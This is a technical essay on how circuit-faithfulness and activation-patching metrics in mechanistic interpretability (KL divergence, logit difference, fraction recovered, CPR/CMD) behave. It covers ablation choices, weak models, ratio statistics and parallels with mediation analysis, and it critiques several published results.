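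The KL divergence between the full model's and the circuit's output distributions is zero when they match and positive otherwise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contrasts this with the logit difference, which can be larger or smaller in a circuit than in the full model. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on one prompt and 2 too low on another, its average over the two prompts equals the full model's, but both prompts add to the KL divergence.

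KL divergence gives most weight to tokens the model considers likely. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that, for small changes, it is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes across tokens. Suppose a patch raises one name's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, so that the logit difference changes by 1. The KL divergence is about 0.12 if each name starts at 50%, but only about 0.00025 if each starts at 0.1%. On a weak model, KL divergence therefore measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, including its mistakes, and may barely reflect the distinction the task tests. It also doesn't reliably reveal negative heads. Using KL divergence, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads when they replaced the second "John", but neither when they replaced the first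 two names.

### The dispute over flipped answers

Makelov and colleagues disagreed with their critics over how to interpret a large change in logit difference that flips almost no answers. The experiment used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in a model's activations such that patching only along it changes the output in a desired way. In GPT-2 small, the researchers looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. They patched between prompts starting "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", aiming to make the model answer with the subject's name instead of the indirect object's.

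Their main metric was the fractional logit difference decrease:

FLDD = 1 − (patched logit difference / clean logit difference)

At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the average preference has switched to the wrong name. They also counted flips, prompts on which the wrong name became the model's top answer. The table shows results for the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer.

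| Patched | FLDD | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction computed from Name Mover attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because models spread their computation across components. Four heads write the signal about name order and three other heads are the main ones that read it, so changing one component will rarely flip an answer. They argue that if changing a single component consistently removes half of the logit difference, changing three like it would robustly flip the answer.

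Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that flip rates of 0.0–4.2% in MLP layers reflect a failure to find relevant structure, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They had seen flip rates around 85% in their own work on another model. They also object that fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) can be large when behaviour doesn't change. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, FLDD is about 50%.

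Makelov and colleagues have the better case on the size of the effect. Their clean logit difference averages about 3.3, so a 46.7% decrease is roughly 1.5 logits, enough to cut typical odds from 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. A count of flipped predictions would miss nearly all of that change. In Wu and colleagues' example, if the two names share all the probability, the clean difference is only 0.02 logits and the patch removes 0.01. Wu and colleagues' objection has little force against Makelov and colleagues' experiment, but it applies fully to a model with a weak clean run, where an FLDD of 50% may reflect almost no change in logits. Reporting the change in logits beside the percentage would show readers which case applies.

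Flips show whether the model's answer changed, which FLDD can't. In the last row of the table, the average preference has fallen below zero, yet fewer than half of the answers flipped. This can happen because a third word can be the model's top answer, and because the average can be below zero even when most prompts aren't.

Neither metric can show that the model normally uses the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues say it probably doesn't, and call the 46.7% effect an illusion. The learned direction combines a part that varies with name order but has no influence on the output with a part that influences the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the first part to change the second. When they removed the part without influence, the effect fell to 13.5%, and they found a direction with an even stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights.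 Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and show that the removal test can reject a good direction. In a toy network built by Makelov and colleagues, the direction that obviously carries the signal keeps only 20% of its effect after the same removal.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. Almost all of the MLP direction's effect is excess by this measure, since patching the whole MLP gives −8%. The learned residual direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also exceeds its whole state, with an effect of 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this kind of excess to training objectives that reward a larger effect.

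Accuracy often doesn't show when a learned direction changes the logit difference by more than the whole input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,103 combinations of model and task where this happened at the last state before the output. In 317 of them, both the direction and the whole-state patch produced the intended answer on every test pair, so their accuracy was identical. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect that the whole state doesn't produce is an illusion or a real but unused capacity of the network.

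## Fraction recovered and the two runs that define it

FLDD divides by the clean logit difference alone. That amounts to assuming that a model deprived of the relevant information would have a logit difference of zero. The fraction recovered uses a second measured run instead. For a single patch, the formula from the worked example is

fraction recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

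and for a circuit C in a full model M, it is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, usually the logit difference, averaged over prompts. The researcher measures m(C) after ablating everything outside the circuit, and m(∅) after ablating every component, which leaves an "empty" circuit. Mueller and colleagues use this formula with activations from counterfactual prompts, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it with mean ablation. Both formulas place a result between a lower reference (the corrupted run or the empty circuit) and an upper one (the clean run or the full model).

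### What the values mean

Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted run has −1, so the total effect is 4.

| Patched logit difference | Fraction recovered | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.5 | Further from the clean run than before |
| −1 | 0 | Same as the corrupted run |
| 1 | 0.5 | Halfway |
| 3 | 1 | Same as the clean run |
| 5 | 1.5 | Past the clean run |

A negative value means that the patch moved the model away from the clean run, not that it switched the model to the wrong answer. In this example, the model already scores the wrong answer higher at a fraction of 0, and it scores the two answers equally at 0.25.

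The fraction recovered stays the same if every logit difference doubles or if all of them rise by the same amount. It also stays the same if the right and wrong answers are swapped, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. The fraction therefore contains no information about which answer is right or how large the logit differences are.

Some studies use the fraction recovered where neither answer is right in the usual sense. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares "safer" with "riskier" as continuations of "I became slightly" and calls the two runs the target and the donor. A value of 1 means only that the patched target has the donor's score. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the logit difference can be negative in the clean run because the token that counts as positive isn't an answer to the clean prompt.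 On some of that paper's inputs, the patched model almost never gives the expected answer, and the fraction shows only how far the logit difference moved.

A value of 1 therefore means that the patch restores this model's own performance, which may be poor. In the weak condition of the worked example, a patch that recovers 100% brings the logit difference back to 0.3 and accuracy back to 56%.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, provide a real case of a high score for a small effect. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful". If Δ is the shift between the two clean conditions and Γ is the shift that patching produces, their score is

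match = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

The match was higher in the case with the smaller shift. When all the Bs came first, the shift was only 0.24 logits, which changes the odds between the two words by about 27%, and patching a single head gave a match of 0.97. When all the Cs came first, the shift was 1.97 logits, and patching twelve heads gave a match of 0.76.

### How the lower reference changes the score

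The faithfulness formula can also be written as one minus a relative shortfall:

faithfulness = 1 − (m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The more the researcher damages the empty circuit, the larger the denominator becomes and the less a given shortfall lowers the fraction recovered. In the table, the strong model has a logit difference of 3.0 and its circuit has 2.0. The weak model has 0.3 and its circuit has 0.

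| Logit difference of the empty circuit | Faithfulness, strong model | Faithfulness, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% |
| −3 | 83% | 91% |
| −10 | 92% | 97% |

The weak model's circuit has no preference between the two answers, but it scores 91% if the empty circuit clearly prefers the wrong one. It then scores higher than the strong model's circuit because it falls fewer logits short of the full model it came from.

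A harsh replacement usually damages the circuit's run too, since the researcher applies it to everything outside the circuit. The score is most misleading when the lower reference includes damage that the circuit's run does not. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) has this problem. Its circuit consists of MLP neurons, and the circuit's run keeps all attention heads and all MLP neurons before layer 16 intact. Its lower reference ablates every head and every MLP neuron in the model. A "circuit" with no late neurons would still have the intact heads and early layers, so it could score well above zero.

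The remedy is to ablate the same pool of components in both runs. In *Slaying the Hydra*, for example, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) search for circuits among attention heads and patch exactly those heads in their lower reference run.

### Retesting published circuits

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for circuits that other researchers had published. They list six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them (edges). Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

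Miller and colleagues' main case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They kept the proposed circuit but varied the test. The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives a score of 87%. The score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so its lower reference is zero, and a negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name.

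| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

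Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%, which worries them because that test best matches the circuit as its discoverers described it. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent.

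The sports-player task shows how the replacement value sets the lower reference. Pythia 2.8B reads an athlete's name, and the researchers check which of three sports gets the highest logit. When they replaced all of the model's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the chance level. When they used activations from an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations favour the other sport. Suppose a circuit is 50% accurate and the full model is 90% accurate. The circuit's faithfulness is then about 30% with the first reference and 56% with the second.

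The published sports circuit itself fell to 0% with activations from other athletes. Miller and colleagues don't consider this a refutation, because the original researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and hadn't claimed to have found the full circuit.

Miller and colleagues also tested tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the true mechanism is known. In one of them, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge. If the edge's value is instead replaced with one from another prompt, the positions are preserved and the circuit can omit the edge. Earlier work had used the circuit defined by zero ablation as the correct answer for search algorithms that replaced values with ones from another prompt, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the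 same type of ablation for both, all three algorithms found the correct circuit.

They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. In the indirect-object task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must also work out that a name comes next, while mean ablation over similar sentences gives it that information. A high score after mean ablation can also be a fairly weak result. *Causal scrubbing* is a stricter test that swaps in activations which should make no difference if the proposed explanation is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

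### The case for a learned replacement

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one replacement value is better than the others. They distinguish two ways ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes the information a component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make later layers treat the prompt as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. A researcher measuring a component's importance should count only the harm from deletion.

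They argue that any replacement chosen independently of the prompt deletes all the information the component carried about the prompt. If one such replacement harms the model more than another, the extra harm must therefore come from spoofing rather than deletion. So they search for the constant that does the least harm, measured by the KL divergence from the full model's output.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zero ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this argument, most of the damage measured with those three older methods is spoofing. Optimal ablation did 89% as much harm as ablation with matched neutral prompts.

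The type of ablation also affects how good a circuit appears. Li and Janson searched for indirect-object circuits with each type. At 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampling. Under the older methods, automatically found circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less loss than the circuit researchers had found by hand, which made the manual circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the manual one.

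This is a good argument for measuring deletion, but a learned constant can also supply useful information about the average prompt. If a weak model mostly answers "yes" whatever the question, the best constants may reproduce that bias. If they do, the empty circuit already matches much of the model's behaviour, and the total effect is small.

Li and Janson also compared two corrupted runs as the lower reference for patching, using facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer's average probability was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% when they hid the subject with random noise, and 8.7% when they hid it with a learned constant. Patching the best window of five attention layers at the final token recovered 20.2% of the drop with noise and 42.6% with the constant.

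The larger denominator explains part of the rise. With noise, the patched run fell short of the clean run by about 14.6 percentage points, and the same shortfall would have given a score of 33% against the lower reference set by the constant. The rest of the rise came from the shortfall shrinking to about 12.6 points. Li and Janson trained the constant to minimise this shortfall, which favours high scores. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, however, the average score fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

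### CPR and CMD

A single faithfulness score depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each method produce circuits of many sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, their two summary scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. They approximate both from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

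The table shows invented curves that stay flat up to half of the edges and then run straight to 1, the value for the full model.

| Faithfulness up to half the edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

CPR rises without limit as a circuit overshoots the full model, while CMD penalizes an overshoot of 0.5 as much as a shortfall of 0.5. The first row also helps explain why random circuits in the benchmark have a CMD of 0.68–0.75, which is about what a method gets if it recovers almost nothing until the circuit contains most of the model.

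Overshoot is common because a circuit that omits harmful components, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, can score the right answer further above the wrong one than the full model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CPRs on the indirect-object task of 3.20 for Gemma-2 and 2.08 for Llama-3.1, using a method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients. The method's CMDs were 0.04 and 0.01, respectively.

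The two scores in each pair describe different circuits. In the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues build circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest positive scores, and circuits for CMD from the edges with the largest absolute scores. No single circuit could have both a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04.

A CMD near zero still doesn't show whether the model is good at the task. Llama-3.1's best CMD on indirect objects is 0.00. The model writes the right name on only about 70% of prompts, but it ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, so the near-zero CMD describes a close match to a model that is strong by logit difference.

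Gemma-2 on the easy science questions is a fairer example. It gets 79% right whether it writes freely or chooses among the four letters, and the best CMD is 0.04, almost as low as Llama's. The circuits may still make different mistakes from the model, because m compares the right letter with only one of the three wrong ones and is averaged over questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

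CMD also depends on the replacement used to find the circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran the same search on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task with three types of ablation and evaluated all the circuits with matched prompts. The CMD was 0.03 for circuits found with matched prompts, 0.28 for those found with averages and 0.29 for those found with learned constants. They expected this because the matched-prompt search is the most similar to the evaluation. Learned constants may measure deletion better, but using them to find circuits did not improve CMD when the evaluation used a different replacement.

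Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that both summaries give too much weight to large circuits. Going from 50% to 51% of a model counts as much as going from 1% to 2%, although nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by 50%. On a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B, both CPR and CMD ranked a method that recovered the behaviour late and then overshot above one that recovered it early. They propose weighting circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale.

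They also add a score for how much the model depends on the circuit, which faithfulness doesn't measure:

kill = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 and a low kill score if backup components take over when the researcher removes it.

### When the model answers wrongly

The denominator of the fraction recovered is the total effect, which is the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one. Its sign depends only on which of the two is larger, not on whether the model is right. If the clean run has a logit difference of −1 and the corrupted run has −3, the model is wrong but the total effect is +2, so a patch that raises the logit difference gets a positive score. If the clean run has 1 and the corrupted run has 2, the model is right but the total effect is −1, so a patch that raises the logit difference gets a negative score.

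Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, changed the formula to deal with wrong answers. Mamba is a recurrent alternative to the transformer, and the version they studied has an accuracy of about 96% on their prompts. They were concerned that, on the prompts where the model is wrong, a search for high scores would select whatever makes it more wrong. They therefore divided by the absolute value of the total effect:

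score = (patched − corrupted) / |clean − corrupted|

When the total effect is positive, this is the ordinary fraction recovered. When it is negative, the sign flips. They describe a score of 1 as acting like the unpatched model, but for a perfect copy of the clean run the formula gives

(clean − corrupted) / |clean − corrupted| = −1

whenever the total effect is negative. The table compares three scores for a prompt with a clean logit difference of −1 and a corrupted one of 1.

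| Patched logit difference | Fraction recovered | Absolute-value version | Match (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, same as the clean run | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −3, past the clean run | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3, towards the right answer | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The absolute-value version measures how much a patch helps the right answer, relative to the size of the total effect, which makes sense when searching for helpful components. The ordinary fraction measures movement towards the clean run, and Li and colleagues' match score measures how closely the patch reproduces the clean effect. On this prompt, a component that fully explains the model's mistake gets the best possible match score but a negative absolute-value score.

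For a model as accurate as Mamba, the difference is probably small. If the total effect were negative on 4% of prompts, a perfect copy of the model would average 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 on the absolute-value score. In the invented example, where the corrupted run always has a logit difference of 0, a perfect copy scores about 0.87 in the strong condition. In the weak condition, the total effect is negative on 44% of prompts, so a perfect copy scores only 0.12. Someone who takes a score of 1 to mean "acts like the clean run" would conclude that this perfect copy had recovered almost nothing.

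*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* avoids the ambiguity by keeping only prompt pairs where the clean logit difference is positive and exceeds the corrupted one by more than 0.5. The fraction recovered and the absolute-value version are then identical, but the results no longer cover prompts the model gets wrong.

### A recovery of 100% from the final layer

In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) reports a perfect fraction recovered as evidence about where a model stores knowledge. The model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 9,958 medical abstracts about epilepsy and related topics. One experiment used the question "What is IEDs?" (interictal epileptiform discharges). Patching the final output layer raised the logit difference from 0.97 in the corrupted run to 2.19, the same value as in the clean run. Bahador concludes that definitional knowledge is localised in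 that layer.

The result follows from the choice of site, because the final output layer produces the logits and the metric is a function of them. Replacing the layer's output with its output from the clean run replaces the corrupted logits with the clean ones, so the fraction recovered must be 1. The same would happen with any question, and even with random weights, provided the two runs differ. Bahador's table describes the patch as replacing the layer's weights, but both runs use the same weights, so that would have recovered 0%. Neither patch could have shown where the model stores the definition.

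It is also unclear whether the model could do the task. The clean prompt contains the question followed by the correct answer, and the corrupted prompt has a wrong answer instead. The metric is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens, measured after the model has read the whole text. It doesn't show whether the model would produce the definition from the question alone, and Bahador gives no accuracy on such questions. The corrupted logit difference is positive, so the model gives the correct answer's tokens higher logits on average even after reading the wrong answer. Some of that difference may come from how common the tokens are.

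Bahador contrasts the 100% with lower figures for a question about what these discharges are associated with, and infers that associative knowledge is more distributed. Two of the lower figures don't match the formula for the fraction recovered.

| Patched layer | Corrupted | Clean | Patched | Reported recovery | Recovery by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feedforward layer | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 56% | 70% |
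| "Convolutional" layer | −1.46 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 13.6% | 86.4% |

The 56% is close to the patched value divided by the clean value, without subtracting the lower reference from either. The 13.6% is the share that the patch failed to recover, so the conclusion that this layer contributes little is backwards. The layer has the dimensions of the first matrix in a GPT-2 MLP, which a widely used implementation labels "Conv1D" even though it isn't convolutional in the usual sense.

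Each figure comes from a single question, and the contrast between the two kinds of knowledge is based on comparing an output layer with layers inside the network. Testing that contrast would require patching the same internal sites for both kinds of question, using prompts that don't contain the answer and that the unmodified model completes correctly.

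## What happens to a ratio when the clean effect is small

Most patching studies, unlike Bahador's, use many prompts, so the fraction recovered is an estimate. A different sample of prompts would change both the amount recovered and the total effect. An error of 0.1 logits in a total effect of 3.0 barely changes the fraction, but the same error in a total effect of 0.3 can lower a fraction of 50% to 38% or raise it to 75%.

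### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

For prompt i, let Rᵢ be the amount recovered (patched minus corrupted) and Tᵢ the total effect (clean minus corrupted). Researchers can combine n prompts in two ways:

mean of ratios = (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ / Tᵢ)

ratio of means = Σ Rᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

| Prompt | Recovered | Total effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.00 |

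The mean of ratios is 0.83 and the ratio of means is 1.7/6.1 = 0.28. The ratio of means also averages the three ratios, but weights each by its prompt's total effect, so prompt C counts for 1.6% instead of a third. Small total effects like prompt C's help explain the extreme outliers among Miller and colleagues' per-prompt percentages.

The weights can be negative, and often are when the model is weak. Suppose a patch recovers 1.0 of a total effect of 2.0 on one prompt and none of a total effect of −1.5 on another. The per-prompt ratios are 0.5 and 0, but the ratio of means is 1.0/0.5 = 2.

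A third option comes from genetics. *LiMA* (Lepik, Auwerx and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a risk factor's effect on a disease passes through proteins and other molecules. It pools many pairs of risk factor and outcome by fitting a straight line through the origin and reporting the slope. In patching terms, the slope is Σ RᵢTᵢ / Σ Tᵢ², an average that weights each ratio by the square of the total effect, so no weight is negative.

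In the worked example, restoring the head adds 0.15 logits on every prompt, and the total effect has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. The four summaries then give:

| Summary | Prompts A to C | Strong condition | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 0.83 | no finite value | no finite value |
| Median of ratios | 0.25 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Ratio of means | 0.28 | 5% | 50% |
| Slope through the origin | 0.25 | 3.5% | 1.1% |

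The mean of ratios has no finite value because normally distributed total effects can be arbitrarily close to zero. Adding prompts doesn't make the average converge, since any new prompt could outweigh all the others. About 4% of prompts in the weak condition and about 1% in the strong condition have a total effect within 0.1 of zero, where the absolute value of the ratio is greater than 1.5.

The median is similar in the two conditions, but it isn't typical of the weak one. In the weak condition, 44% of the ratios are negative, so the median falls among the small positive ratios, where the total effect is about 3.4. Only 6% of prompts have a larger total effect. The slope is low because it measures how much recovery grows with the total effect, and this head adds the same amount on every prompt. The ratio of means is the easiest to interpret, as the share of the average total effect that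 the patch restores. If a paper reports a "fraction recovered" in the weak condition without naming the summary, the figure could be 50%, 4% or 1%.

### An interval for the ratio

Fieller's method, published in 1954, gives a confidence interval for a ratio of two estimates. Let a be the average amount recovered and b the average total effect, with standard errors s_a and s_b and covariance s_ab. If the true fraction is θ, then a − θb is zero on average, and its variance is

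s_a² − 2θ s_ab + θ² s_b²

The 95% interval contains every θ for which a − θb is within z = 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(a − θb)² ≤ z² (s_a² − 2θ s_ab + θ² s_b²)

This is a quadratic inequality in θ, and the limits are its two roots:

θ = [ab − z²s_ab ± √((ab − z²s_ab)² − (b² − z²s_b²)(a² − z²s_a²))] / (b² − z²s_b²)

With a standard deviation of 2 across 400 prompts, the total effect has a standard error of 0.10. Suppose the amount recovered is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.05, and the two errors are independent.

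| Total effect | Estimated fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.16 to 1.59 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | below −3.09 or above 0.26 |

In the second row, the data are compatible with a head that restores a sixth of the effect and with one that overshoots the clean run by more than half. In the third row, the interval is unbounded. This happens whenever the total effect is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, because a total effect that might be zero allows a fraction of any size, positive or negative. The data in that row rule out only the values between −3.09 and 0.26. If the amount recovered were also uncertain, say 0.05 with the same standard error, they would rule out nothing. With independent errors, the interval covers every possible value when

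(a / s_a)² + (b / s_b)² < z²

If the measured total effect equals its true average of 0.3, the weak condition needs about 170 prompts for a bounded interval, while the strong condition needs two. A researcher would need 40,000 prompts in the weak condition to measure the total effect with the same relative precision that 400 prompts give in the strong condition.

The two errors are rarely independent, because both quantities come from the same prompts and subtract the same corrupted logit difference, and a head may contribute more on prompts where the clean model is more confident. In the second row, a correlation of 0.8 between the errors would narrow the interval to 0.29–0.86, while a correlation of −0.8 would widen it to 0.11–2.23. Correlation doesn't affect whether the interval is bounded, which depends only on the total effect and its standard error.

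A paired bootstrap accounts for the correlation automatically. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's clean, corrupted and patched values together, and computes the ratio of means. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) reports bootstrap intervals for patching in Qwen2.5-7B. When the model predicted the next symbol in a random binary sequence, patching a full activation vector at layer 24 restored 0.887 of the logit difference, with an interval of 0.838–0.939. On another task, the score at the same layer was 0.510, with an interval of 0.503–0.518. The first interval is nearly seven times as wide, which could come from a smaller total effect or from a patch whose effect varies more between prompts. The average total effect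 and its standard error would distinguish the two.

The bootstrap gives finite confidence limits for a ratio even when the correct interval is unbounded. *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (Bansak, 2018) draws on earlier work showing that any method that can't produce unbounded intervals may fall far short of its stated confidence level. Standard methods work approximately when the denominator's confidence interval excludes zero, and Bansak recommends computing the ratio only in that case.

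Some methods are still better than others when the total effect passes that test. In the second row, the total effect is three standard errors from zero. The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate. Its interval, 0.04–0.96, excludes the overshoot that Fieller's interval includes. A percentile bootstrap would come close to Fieller's limits, because a resampled total effect would be negative only about once in 700 draws.

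### The proportion mediated

Medicine and psychology have long used the same ratio. Mediation analysis asks how much of an exposure's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. The effect through the mediator is the indirect effect, and the remainder is the direct effect:

proportion mediated = indirect effect / total effect

In patching, the exposure is the change from the corrupted to the clean prompt, the mediator is the patched component, and the outcome is the logit difference. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues, 2021) lists two kinds of indirect effect. The "pure" indirect effect comes from changing the mediator while the exposure stays at its baseline, as in denoising. The "total" indirect effect comes from changing the mediator while the exposure is present, as in noising. The fraction recovered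 by denoising is therefore the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect. The two indirect effects can differ when the mediator interacts with other parts of the system, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case.

Rijnhart and colleagues reviewed 174 observational health studies from 2015 to 2019. The most common measure of effect size was the proportion mediated, used in 65 studies. Of those, 21 had fewer than 500 participants, and the measure was unstable below that size in a 1995 simulation. The reviewers also warn that it can fall outside 0 to 1 when direct and indirect effects oppose each other, and that it can be large even when the effects are trivial. In these situations, they suggest reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval instead.

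The threshold of 500 is only a rough guide. *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* (Miočević, O’Rourke and colleagues, 2017) simulated 320 combinations of sample size and effect size, with 1,000 datasets for each. The samples ranged from 10 to 1,000, and each of the three paths (exposure to mediator, mediator to outcome, and direct) was zero, small, medium or large. With at least 500 observations and a medium or large direct effect, the bias in the proportion mediated never exceeded 5%. With a zero or small direct effect, the proportion could still be badly biased at 500 and 1,000 observations, and larger samples did not consistently narrow its intervals.

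Miočević and colleagues got better results by dividing the indirect effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. In the worked example, an equivalent measure would be 0.15/2 = 0.075 in both conditions, since the clean logit difference has the same standard deviation in each. This measure doesn't divide by the total effect, so it doesn't become huge when that effect is small, but it also no longer gives the indirect effect as a share of the total.

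Two studies in genetics support requiring a minimum total effect. Both use Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment. Carter, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, simulated 5,000 people and got implausible estimates of the proportion mediated when there was no true total effect, and very imprecise ones when it was weak. Lepik and colleagues ran 300 simulated analyses per scenario, typically with 300,000 people for the exposure and outcome and 10,000 for the mediators, and found that individual estimates could be extreme with any of the three methods they used. They suggest considering mediation only when the total effect is at least 0.1 on a standardised scale, but warn that a strict cut-off could miss real mediation of smaller effects.

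These sample sizes don't transfer directly to patching. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without an exposure, so mediation studies estimate average effects from differences between people, and they often measure the mediator with error. A patching researcher can run the same prompt under every condition and record the activations exactly, so the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from which prompts are in the sample. A small denominator affects the ratio in the same way in both fields, so the useful check is the total effect divided by its standard error, not the number of prompts.

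### Effects that oppose each other

A small total effect may mean that little happens inside the model, or that large effects cancel. In *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026) simulated both effects that agree and effects that cancel. Each scenario had 10,000 datasets of 500 observations and a direct effect of 0.40.

| Indirect effect | Total effect | True proportion | Middle half of estimates | Full range of estimates |
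|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.56 |
| −0.20 | 0.20 | −1 | −1.25 to −0.81 | −10.2 to −0.39 |
| −0.38 | 0.02 | −19 | −10.7 to 8.6 | −13,786 to 24,333 |

In the last row, even the sign of the estimate is unreliable, although the sample size is the usual 500.

Sium and colleagues propose two measures that stay between 0 and 1. The mediated magnitude share compares the sizes of the two effects regardless of sign, and the degree of suppression shows how much of their combined size cancels:

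mediated magnitude share = |indirect| / (|direct| + |indirect|)

degree of suppression = 1 − |total| / (|direct| + |indirect|)

Their example is a programme to discourage steroid use among high school football players. It lowered the players' intention to use steroids by 0.139 overall, but it also gave them more reasons to use them, which raised the intention by 0.042. The direct effect was −0.181. The proportion mediated is 0.042/−0.139 = −0.30, the mediated magnitude share is 0.042/0.223 = 0.19, and the degree of suppression is 0.38.

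For patching, suppose the weak condition's total effect of 0.3 consists of +1.8 from helpful heads and −1.5 from harmful ones. Their fractions of the total effect are 600% and −500%. The magnitude shares of 55% and 45%, together with the 91% degree of suppression, describe these opposing effects much more clearly.

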